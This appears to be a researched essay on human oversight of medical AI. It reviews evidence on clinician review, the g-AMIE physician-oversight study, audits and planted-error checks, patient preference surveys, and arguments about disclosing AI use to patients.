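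That experiment would need roughly 24,000 patients in each group to detect a fall in serious harm from two patients per 1,000 to one, assuming the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. Waits and missed doses are far more common, so a few hundred patients might be enough to show how review affects them. Evidence about these problems will therefore probably arrive well before evidence about the rare harm that review prevents, and a state that acts on the first evidence it gets could remove a safeguard before anyone has measured its benefit.

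## Can clinician review be organised so that it catches errors?

Defenders of review have a strong reply, which is that these results may reflect poor arrangements rather than a flaw in review itself. Many of the clinicians in these studies knew little about the AI they were reviewing, and clinicians in ordinary practice are also short of time and risk blame for disagreeing with it. If the arrangements are at fault, better ones should let clinicians correct more of an AI's errors without also wrongly overriding it more often.

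### Four conditions for effective review

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen defend this view in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Duke Health's summary, *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a clinician's judgement protects patients only if the clinician knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them and can intervene in practice. The three want hospitals to design for these conditions from the purchase of an AI to its retirement, rather than rely on individual clinicians to stay vigilant.

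A reviewer who is an expert in the disease can still lack the knowledge needed to catch an algorithm's error. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an example from the law professor Nicholson Price. An algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings. A radiologist at another hospital who saw one X-ray and one result at a time would have had little chance of working this out.

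Hospitals use AI to save time on tasks such as drafting replies to patients' messages, and clinicians often have little time for these tasks. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, some of the AI's drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. Physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. We can't tell how much of this was due to haste. But *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) observes that many review tools spread the work over several screens, so approving a draft takes longer than producing it. It proposes a single page that shows each section of the draft beside the patient's data and marks what is missing.

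An endocrinologist who disagrees with an AI about a thyroid nodule has the formal authority to override it, but Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that the doctor must then document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) report on simulated consultations in which British clinicians used six forms of AI support with actors as patients. Clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. A doctor who expects to be liable may choose whichever answer is easier to defend.

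A clinician's power to intervene can also be too narrow to fix the problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that an endoscopist can't inspect the AI's training data, change its updates or independently detect that its performance has drifted. An endoscopist who suspects that a software update has made the AI worse can only correct its errors one patient at a time.

These failures don't explain all the poor results, because many of the experiments already met some of the conditions. The doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial spent more than ten minutes on each case, and nobody penalised them for disagreeing with the AI. The physicians whose accuracy fell when they received advice with planted errors had completed 20 hours of training. They could also choose whether to consult the AI, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

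The conditions also do more to help clinicians reject an AI's answer than to help them recognise when it is right. Authority and the ability to intervene make all overrides easier, including mistaken ones. In the lung trial, most mistaken overrides came from pathologists who were confident in their own wrong diagnosis, and more authority would not have corrected that error.

### An AI that asks the questions and a doctor who gives the advice

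Google researchers built an arrangement that meets more of the conditions. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a medical chatbot with a "guardrail" against giving individual advice.

The AI interviews the patient by text. It takes a history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to narrow the list. It is not allowed to tell the patient a diagnosis or recommend a treatment, and a second program checks every reply for such advice before the patient sees it. The AI then summarises the conversation and asks the patient for corrections. After the interview, it writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

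A doctor reviews all this later, when convenient. The screen shows the note beside the full transcript, and the doctor can edit any part of the note before either authorising the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives the AI's conclusions only after the doctor has approved them.

To test this, actors played patients in 60 invented cases. They went through each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice and write a note for review. Twenty doctors with more experience then oversaw the cases, without knowing whether an AI or a person had done the interview. Other doctors rated the notes before and after the overseers edited them.

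| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |

The first three rows probably overstate how well the AI compares with doctors, because doctors don't normally interview patients by text while withholding their opinion, and these doctors had no training in it. Vedadi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a measure of how clinicians perform in practice.

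The last row is more relevant to the safety function because it compares the same AI's work before and after review. The overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The edits also tended to worsen its choice of tests, though they improved its plans for follow-up. Raters judged that overseers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

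The same overseers, using the same screen, more often improved the notes that people had written. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which review helps less as the draft gets better. Distrust of machines probably isn't the main cause, since the overseers didn't know who had done each interview, although g-AMIE's longer notes may have revealed which ones it had done. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some of the decline could be a statistical effect, because notes that score very well on a first rating tend to score lower on a second.

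The ratings may also have missed some of the good the overseers did. Overseers consistently corrected details that the AI had made up, and they often added instructions to seek more urgent care, which would not show up in a score for diagnosis. The arrangement could also have been better. Overseers had no specific training, and several said afterwards that they had wanted to contact the patient directly. They could request a follow-up but couldn't ask the patient a quick question, so the fourth condition was only partly met.

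Overseeing g-AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation did in an earlier study. That saving is useful, but it comes from comparing two separate studies, and overseers found the work demanding. All the patients were actors with scripted illnesses, so we don't know how the overseers would have done with real patients or a full day's queue. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the research.

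A cardiology trial gives a more favourable picture of review. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with a version of AMIE and reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and their assessments with the AI contained fewer errors overall. They could also question the AI, which corrected itself when asked about a hallucination, whereas g-AMIE's overseers worked from a finished note and a transcript. The trial did not directly test the AI acting alone, so it can't show how much the cardiologists' review added to the AI's accuracy.

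### Other ways to arrange review

Other arrangements change when clinicians see the AI's output, or which cases they see at all.

| Arrangement | How it could help | Evidence from clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician judges first, then sees the AI's answer | The clinician has an independent view to compare with it | Tested on written cases |
| AI withholds doubtful answers and defers to the clinician | The clinician can't follow a wrong answer they never see | Tested on written cases |
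| Clinician and AI take separate cases | Neither can mislead the other | Mainly a proposal |
| Clinicians audit a sample | A worsening AI comes to light | Proposed, and part of Utah's plan |
| Hospital plants known errors | The hospital learns how many errors its reviewers catch | Used in experiments, proposed for routine care |

Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer protects clinicians from the AI's errors but may make them stick to their own. In the nephrology trial, which worked this way, doctors almost never abandoned a correct first answer but did not fix about half of their correctable mistakes. Everett and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tried both orders in their trials, and neither order had a clear advantage. Judging first also saves the clinician no time. A radiologist would have to read the whole X-ray before opening the AI's draft, which removes much of the reason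 for having a draft.

Sarah Jabbour, who led the earlier experiment on biased AI, has since tested withholding doubtful answers more directly, again using cases of acute respiratory failure. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments in written cases based on real patients. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, a chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none.

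Clinicians first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system hid predictions likely to mislead and showed a message saying that the model "defers to you". The results below cover only the conditions for which the system would hide the AI's prediction.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments that clinicians missed | Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave |
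|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's predictions stopped clinicians from giving extra unneeded treatments, but they still missed about as many needed ones as when the predictions misled them. Every clinician in that group had acknowledged that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or given more weight to the conditions with predictions shown. For respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unnecessary one.

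Experience with such tools might help. Among clinicians who had used clinical decision support before, the share of missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among those who hadn't. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians. The test also favoured the method, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. In practice, an AI system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong, and it would show some of them.

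A more radical version sends doubtful cases to a clinician and lets the AI finish the rest. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* is a regulatory case study, not a trial, of a design for prostate scans in which the AI rules out clear cases and passes uncertain ones to radiologists. Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have likewise proposed that clinicians and AI should handle separate cases where possible. Clinicians who don't see the AI's cases can't wrongly override it, but they can't catch its errors either. In PRAIM, this design would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the mammograms the AI classified as normal.

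Audits can reveal problems that no single case would show. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) argues that individual reviewers miss harms that fall on particular groups of patients. An auditor who compares hundreds of cases is more likely to notice them, but small audits are slow to detect a rise in errors. Suppose an AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month, 1% of them wrongly, and doctors check 5% of the renewals. They would expect to find about five errors a month, or ten if the AI's error rate doubled. If the hospital investigated only when they found ten or more in a month, it would miss the doubling in nearly half of all months, even if the doctors noticed every error in the sample. About 200 patients would receive a wrong renewal in each of those months.

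A hospital could measure how well its radiologists catch AI errors by planting errors for them to find. An AI that errs once in 400 films makes about 50 errors in 20,000 films, but the hospital won't know which films they are. If it planted 50 errors and radiologists caught 20, it could estimate that they catch between roughly 28% and 54% of errors of that kind. The planted errors might also keep radiologists alert, since AHRQ warns that vigilance declines when errors are rare. The hospital would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient. It would also need to check radiologists' overrides separately, because planted errors don't measure how often radiologists make correct reports wrong.

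### When no suitable reviewer is available

Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (*Emory Law Journal*) that the idea of the physician bearing final responsibility poorly reflects modern medicine. He says clinicians are often ineffective overseers because they lack time and training and tend to defer to machines, and that often no suitable clinician is available. Better-organised review could make clinicians more effective overseers, but it would not supply one where none is available. Price told Michigan Law that a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work loses its value if an ophthalmologist has to double-check every answer.

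In the short term, Price accepts that clinicians will stay in the loop. He wants regulators and hospitals to give them clear and limited tasks, train and support them, and keep monitoring how well clinician and AI work together. In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as independent tools that can work where medical expertise is scarce. The FDA would require developers to examine how their systems perform with minimal oversight, and experts would later check random samples of the systems' work.

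The long-term plan amounts to replacing the human in the loop with testing and audits. Price's case for it is strongest where the alternative to an unreviewed AI is no care. *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* (Price, 2024) adds that rules and designs often assume a well-trained reviewer with plenty of time, and that systems built on that assumption may fail when no such reviewer is available.

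Even efficient review can leave many patients without care. Suppose a clinic's doctors have time for 100 consultations a week, but 300 patients need one. If overseeing an AI takes 60% as long as a consultation, as with g-AMIE, the doctors could oversee about 167 patients, and 133 would still go without. Suppose also that the AI's plan is wrong for 10% of patients and review reduces this to 6%, which is more favourable to review than g-AMIE's results were. With review, about 157 patients would get a correct plan and 10 a wrong one. Without review, 270 would get a correct plan and 30 a wrong one. Dropping review would then do more good overall unless the harm from a wrong plan was more than about five and a half times the benefit of a correct one. The doctors could also spend their 100 consultations on the hardest cases.

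For some drugs, a wrong plan could easily be that harmful. Review may also take more time than in this example. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in real-world pilots, clinicians needed to edit nearly all AI-drafted replies before sending them, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Vedadi and colleagues describe a telehealth service, Alan, that assigns every conversation with its chatbot to a general practitioner, who must rate each reply within 15 minutes. This protects patients quickly, but the service can't grow faster than its supply of doctors.

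Some arrangements use scarce experts more sparingly. Vedadi and colleagues also describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, who receive only a few weeks of training. When it can't answer a question, it passes the question to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer the system can reuse. One review can help many later patients, but the nurse-midwives won't see questions that the chatbot answers confidently but wrongly.

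An AI may also be less reliable at poorer clinics than at the hospital where its developers tested it, as the pneumonia algorithm was. Price acknowledges that many smaller hospitals lack the staff and equipment to test an AI locally. His plan would still need experts, but a regional team could test one system for dozens of clinics, while individual review needs a clinician for every patient.

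## Do patients want a clinician involved, and why?

An AI that works without a clinician can help people who have no doctor nearby, but only if they are willing to use it. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady, Price and colleagues surveyed 3,000 US adults to find out how much a clinician's presence matters to patients (*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### A choice between two visits

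Respondents imagined that they had a rash, which could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies, and that a booth at a nearby clinic would photograph it and an AI would give an initial diagnosis. Each respondent read descriptions of two visits, chose one, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. They did this six times, with a new pair each time. Every visit involved AI and cost the same.

The researchers randomly varied six attributes of the visits: whether a clinician was present, how the AI performed compared with doctors, what data it had learned from, and whether the FDA, the Mayo Clinic (a prestigious American medical centre) or the local hospital had approved it.

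Because attributes were assigned at random, the visits with a clinician had good AIs, bad AIs and FDA approval about as often as the visits without one. If respondents chose the visits with a clinician more often, the clinician must be the reason. The effect is the difference between the rates at which they chose the two kinds of visit. Respondents also never had to say that they valued a clinician, which people might do because it sounds sensible.

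| Attribute of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
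| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No Mayo Clinic certification | +11.1 |
| Local hospital certification | No local certification | +7.8 |

An effect of 18.4 points means that respondents chose about 59% of the visits with a clinician and 41% of those without. These figures include pairs in which both visits had a clinician or neither did. If visits were equally likely to be assigned a clinician or not, respondents chose the visit with a clinician about 68% of the time when only one of the two had one. The rest of the time they chose the visit without one, presumably because it offered something they wanted more.

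Bracic and colleagues described the clinician only as "present during the visit". They meant this to stand for a human in the loop, but they didn't tell respondents that the clinician would check the AI's diagnosis. Some respondents may have wanted a person to examine the rash or answer questions, so the result may not apply to a radiologist who signs a report without meeting the patient.

### What patients would trade for a clinician

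Improving the AI from worse than a general practitioner to as good as one increased its appeal to respondents about as much as adding a clinician did. So, on average, respondents found an AI that matched a general practitioner but worked without a clinician about as appealing as a worse AI with one. Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most.

That is true across the whole range they tested, but the range started with an AI too inaccurate for most hospitals to want. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than having a clinician added. If the effects add up, a clinic whose AI already matches a general practitioner couldn't make up for removing the clinician by improving accuracy alone and would also need something else, such as FDA approval.

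However, the value patients place on a clinician's presence may depend on how well the AI performs. The figure of 18.4 is an average across all levels of AI performance. Suppose a clinician's presence was worth 36 points when the AI was worse than a general practitioner, 20 when it was equal to one, 12 when it matched a specialist and 4 when it was better than a specialist. The average would be 18, the same as if the clinician were worth 18 points at every level, but patients would hardly miss the clinician once the AI was excellent. Bracic and colleagues report only averages and say that their design can't evaluate combinations, so we can't tell from the survey whether patients would accept an excellent AI on its own.

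*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) reexamined three of those experiments. When the AI was more accurate than the human, participants' average ratings favoured the AI in every comparison, ranging from 4.6 to 6.0 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference.

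Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. People weigh having a human provider against accuracy and price, and a large enough gap in accuracy can outweigh the preference for a human. In one of their experiments, having a human provider mattered slightly more than accuracy, but the providers' accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%. A wider range would probably have made accuracy matter more.

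### Preferences outside the United States

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 choice-experiment studies, most from outside the US. Effectiveness was the most important attribute in 17 of the 30 uses of AI covered. This count includes some studies of clinicians, but patients and the public also put effectiveness first most often.

People were willing to pay more for care that involved a human. Australians asked about radiotherapy would pay US$79 more for an AI that assisted with diagnosis and treatment than for one that worked autonomously. Chinese tuberculosis patients would pay about US$3 more for a service from an AI and a physician than for one from an AI alone. The services and incomes differ too much for the two sums to be compared.

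The largest survey of patients is *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, in which Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) questioned 13,806 people at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. One question was who should make a diagnosis if AI and physicians were equally accurate.

| Preferred arrangement | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 6.6% |
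| Both, and physicians make the final decision | 72.9% |
| Both, with equal authority | 13.6% |
| Both, and the AI makes the final decision | 2.5% |
| AI alone | 4.4% |

The share who wanted physicians to have the final say ranged from 67% in Asia to 80% in Australia. Hospitals gave the survey to whoever was willing to fill it in, mostly in radiology departments. This was in 2023, when many patients knew little about AI, but newer results are similar. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* (2026) reports that 82% of 313 patients in an American safety-net health system, which serves people with few other options, stressed clinician oversight.

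In surveys like these, a patient can tick "physicians make the final decision" without having to wait longer for a result or accept a less accurate one. The surveys are good evidence that patients would like a clinician involved, but the choice experiments are better evidence of what they would give up for it.

### The reasons behind the preference

When Bracic and colleagues asked respondents to explain their first choice, 23% mentioned the clinician, but we can't tell from this figure what they wanted the clinician for. Patients might expect a clinician to be more accurate, fear that an AI will ignore what is unique about them, want explanation and empathy, or want someone to answer for mistakes. A clinician's signature on an AI's report would address some of these concerns much better than others.

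Expecting fewer errors explains only part of patients' preference for a clinician, because evidence that an AI is more accurate weakens the preference without removing it. In *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) asked 2,675 US adults to imagine that their doctor suspected leukaemia or sleep apnoea. Respondents chose between a human specialist and a clinic where an AI made the diagnosis, and 52.9% chose the specialist. Some also read that scientific studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists. This raised the odds of choosing the AI by 48%, enough to turn an even split into about 60 to 40.

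Together, these figures imply that nearly half of the people who read that the AI was more accurate still chose the specialist. They may not have believed it, or they may have wanted something other than accuracy. Busch and colleagues told patients to assume equal accuracy, and most still gave physicians the final say, which points to the second explanation. But some of those patients may have thought that two opinions are safer than one. The trials comparing doctors using AI with AI alone suggest that this is often wrong when the AI is strong.

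Patients may want a clinician involved because they worry that an AI is less able than a human to account for their own characteristics and circumstances. Longoni and colleagues call this concern "uniqueness neglect". They found that resistance to AI was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the care was described as personalised, when the care was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. A patient quoted in *Perceptions and insights* (2025), a study of an AI-assisted psychiatric triage system in a hospital, worried that the system could miss "anyone or anything that fits outside the box".

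Robertson and colleagues found that telling people the AI would use 36 measurements specific to them made no significant difference to their odds of choosing it. Telling them that a trained counsellor would interview them for 45 minutes about their life and values raised those odds by 27%. People seem to have wanted a person to listen to them more than they wanted a personalised calculation, even though the counsellor could not change the AI's diagnosis.

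The concern is reasonable when the AI lacks a relevant fact, but a reviewer who sees only the image and the AI's answer lacks that fact too. Someone who talks to the patient before the AI reaches its conclusion may help more than someone who signs off afterwards.

In the survey by Busch and colleagues, 70% of patients preferred an AI with high accuracy and understandable reasoning to a more accurate AI whose reasoning they couldn't follow. The question gave no size for the accuracy gap, and people might answer differently if it were large. In Zhang and colleagues' review, explainability was the most important attribute for only one of the 30 uses of AI.

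Robertson and colleagues expected people to accept the AI more readily if their family doctor promised to explain its results and consider them in the final decision. The promise made no significant difference. But the doctor made the same promise about the specialist's results, so it gave respondents little reason to switch from the specialist to the AI. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that patients don't care about having a doctor explain the result.

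**Someone to answer for mistakes.** The best support for this reason comes from choice experiments in Denmark and Singapore, one in each country, in which Zhang and colleagues found that responsibility mattered most to the public, ahead of effectiveness. Interviews suggest a similar concern. In *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care*, Jackson (2026) comments on a synthesis of interview studies in which patients worried about losing trust in health systems' accountability. Human oversight was also one of the five main themes in workshops with 11 people with Parkinson's disease, clinicians and other experts, described in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025).

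A hospital could answer for the AI in place of a doctor, but many patients may not find that reassuring. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,039 US adults in 2023 and found that 65.8% had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 57.7% had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them. People who had experienced discrimination in healthcare were less trusting, while knowing more about AI made no clear difference. Nong and Platt did not ask whether a named doctor would help, but their results suggest that a hospital's promise to take responsibility will mainly persuade people who already trust the hospital.

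### Adding a doctor's name to the AI's advice

If patients want a clinician involved, they should trust an AI's advice more when they learn that a doctor has checked it. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,280 people that tested this. Participants read four short online exchanges in which someone asked a medical question, on topics such as acid reflux or quitting smoking, and received an answer. Everyone read the same answers, but one group believed a physician had written them, another an AI, and a third a physician and an AI together.

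People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought an AI was involved, and in the second experiment they were also less willing to follow it. These drops were fairly small, between a fifth and a third of a standard deviation. Adding the physician did not restore trust. In the first experiment, people rated advice from the physician and AI together no differently from advice from the AI alone, and the second showed the same pattern. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

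ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them, so only the label describing both steps was accurate. Participants trusted answers with that label no more than answers labeled as AI.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found something similar in a smaller experiment, reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They told 100 people that the answers they were reading came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them than under either of the other labels. People also rate physicians who use AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, according to *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

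These results seem to conflict with those of Bracic and colleagues, whose respondents clearly preferred an AI with a clinician to an AI without one. The methods may explain part of the difference. Bracic and colleagues' respondents saw the two options side by side, so they could notice that one lacked a clinician. Each of Reis and colleagues' participants saw only one label and had nothing to compare it with. A patient who receives a report also has no alternative to compare it with.

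The doctor's role also differed between the experiments. In the experiment where Longoni and colleagues found that human oversight removed people's reluctance, a human made the decision and the AI supported it. In Reis and colleagues' second experiment, the AI produced the advice and a doctor revised it. Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a human and an AI together much more when assured that the human would stay in charge of the decision. Ten Danish patients interviewed about AI in general practice also accepted it if their doctor kept the central role, according to *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (2025).

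If that explanation is right, many human-in-the-loop rules involve clinicians in the less reassuring way. A radiologist who approves an AI's draft is closer to the doctor who revised a chatbot's answer than to a doctor who makes the decision with an AI's help. NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers* concluded from the 2019 experiments that physicians should "verify and endorse" an AI's recommendations. Reis and colleagues' results suggest that this may not be enough to reassure patients.

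### What people do when AI is available

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people imagining a medical problem. At the end of their second experiment, Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice. Among those who had read about a physician, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those who had read about an AI and 22.9% of those who had read about both. The differences were not statistically significant. The group that read about an AI had rated the advice lower, but was about as interested in trying the service. Saving a link takes little effort, though, and doesn't show that someone would follow a diagnosis.

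Many people already ask an AI about their health without a clinician. *Artificial intelligence in genomic medicine* (2026) cites a survey in which 17% of US adults, and 25% of those under 30, used chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice. The survey was already more than a year old, so the share is probably higher now. But this doesn't show that people would let an AI make the final decision, since a chatbot is free and immediate, and they can still see a doctor later.

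The trial of eye screening for young people with diabetes comes closer to a real medical choice. Far more of them completed the autonomous AI examination than completed a referral to a specialist. The families had already agreed to join a study of AI, so they were probably more open to it than most. Even so, a general preference for doctors did not stop them from using an AI that was in the room when the alternative was another appointment. The surveys that ask patients to choose between a doctor and an AI that are equally easy to reach don't measure this effect of convenience.

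### Whether the reassurance tracks real protection

A patient who trusts a report because a clinician was involved is relying on the clinician to have improved it. A study by Shekar and colleagues bears on whether the patient could tell if the report was wrong. They took medical questions from an online service where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy. In one experiment, members of the public then judged a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

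| | AI answers with high accuracy | AI answers with low accuracy | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who judged the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Willingness to follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them. In a separate experiment, participants could tell whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

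"Low accuracy" here includes answers that most of the physicians rated "maybe" as well as those they rejected, so not all of these answers were wrong or dangerous. The doctors' answers were short, sometimes clumsy forum posts, which readers found harder to understand. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the result is about people's ability to spot bad advice, and newer models' mistakes are probably no easier to spot.

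Accuracy affects trust less than other cues do. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026) found that people gave more credit to advice from a nurse than to the same kind of advice from an AI, but whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more than who gave it. Bracic and colleagues note that patients' trust in clinicians is also associated with how empathetic, communicative and familiar with the patient the clinician seems, and not directly with competence.

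Patients can see that a doctor is present or has signed the report, but not how carefully the doctor looked, so they have little way of knowing whether the review protects them. A reviewer who never corrects anything could still reassure them. Even an excellent review might not increase their trust in the hospital if they learn only that an AI wrote the report and a doctor revised it.

A small change to Bracic and colleagues' experiment would show how much of the preference depends on a belief about safety. Their respondents learned whether a clinician was present but not how the clinician affected the number of errors. Researchers could tell one group that the clinician reduces wrong diagnoses from 10 to 6 in every 100, and a second group that the clinician increases them from 2 to 3. Respondents in the second group who still chose the clinician would want something other than protection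 from errors, enough to accept one more wrong diagnosis in every 100.

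## Must patients be told about the AI, and may they refuse it?

The survey respondents could weigh an AI's accuracy against a clinician's presence because the researchers had told them about both. In practice, patients often don't know that AI was used in their care.

Disclosure is one of several things a hospital might owe patients. If an AI drafts a chest X-ray report and a radiologist signs it, disclosure means telling the patient that an AI drafted it. Consent means asking the patient's permission before the AI reads the X-ray. Under a right to refuse, a patient who says no still gets a report from a radiologist working without the AI. Under a right to human review, the AI may read the X-ray, but the patient can insist that a radiologist look at it too. A hospital can offer disclosure alone, but the other three depend on it because patients can't refuse or question an AI they don't know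 is being used.

### Why a doctor's involvement seems to settle the matter

Doctors seldom tell patients about the software that supports their decisions. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) gives the example of automatic electrocardiogram readers, which affect treatment. The usual defence is that patients rely on the doctor's judgement, and doctors don't list everything that shaped it. Hatherley's *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024) quotes the law professor Glenn Cohen, who compares an AI's advice to a half-remembered lecture, a journal article or the doctor's last 30 patients.

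If that comparison holds, a clinician's involvement makes the other protections unnecessary too, because the patient's consent to the treatment covers whatever informed the recommendation, and a patient who wants a human to decide already has one. American law tends to support this view. The law professor Sara Gerke says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there is little case law, and that informed consent doctrine doesn't necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases.

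Some patients see no need to be told. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, one patient compared the doctor to a plumber, whose customers don't care about the choice of tools. Another wanted to be told that the doctor's opinion had been "influenced by artificial intelligence".

*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* rejects the comparison of AI with ordinary tools or a colleague's advice. AI tools often can't explain their output and have an uneven record of clinical benefit. They also tend to prompt an action rather than supply information, and they usually appear on the screen without the clinician asking. Some of this is also true of older software, such as drug-interaction alerts, which doctors don't disclose either. The comparison fails more clearly when the AI's answer becomes the default. If a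 radiologist approves an AI's draft without forming an independent view, the radiologist has adopted the AI's judgement, and the patient may wrongly believe they are relying on the radiologist's opinion.

### Four arguments for disclosure

Hatherley argues that clinicians who use AI only to support their decisions do nothing wrong by not telling patients about it. He examines four opposing arguments, which appeal to risk, materiality, autonomy and rights.

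The argument from risk is that patients should know about the dangers an AI exposes them to. The AI may perform worse in a new hospital or for some ethnic groups, and attackers could tamper with its input. Hatherley thinks people exaggerate the danger of tampering, because such attacks are more likely to serve insurance fraud than to interfere with care. His main reply is that a hospital should fix an unsafe system, restrict it or stop using it, and that asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospital and the developer. He also sees a double standard, since nobody requires doctors to disclose their unconscious biases.

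This reply shows that disclosure can't replace safety work, but patients may still be able to use the information. If a skin AI has performed poorly on dark skin, a patient with dark skin who knows this could ask the dermatologist for a closer look.

Informed consent law requires doctors to disclose material facts, meaning those that would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. Jessica Findley and colleagues argue that AI use is material because many patients would decide differently if they knew about it. Surveys give this some support. Stanford Health Policy cites findings that 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable with a physician relying on AI and that 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified.

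Hatherley replies that preferences alone can't create a duty to disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them he is gay. Hatherley adds that an aversion to algorithms is irrational, so a reasonable patient wouldn't act on it. His first point is persuasive. In the second, he assumes that patients who object to an AI do so out of this aversion, but some may have good reasons, such as that the AI wasn't tested on people like them.

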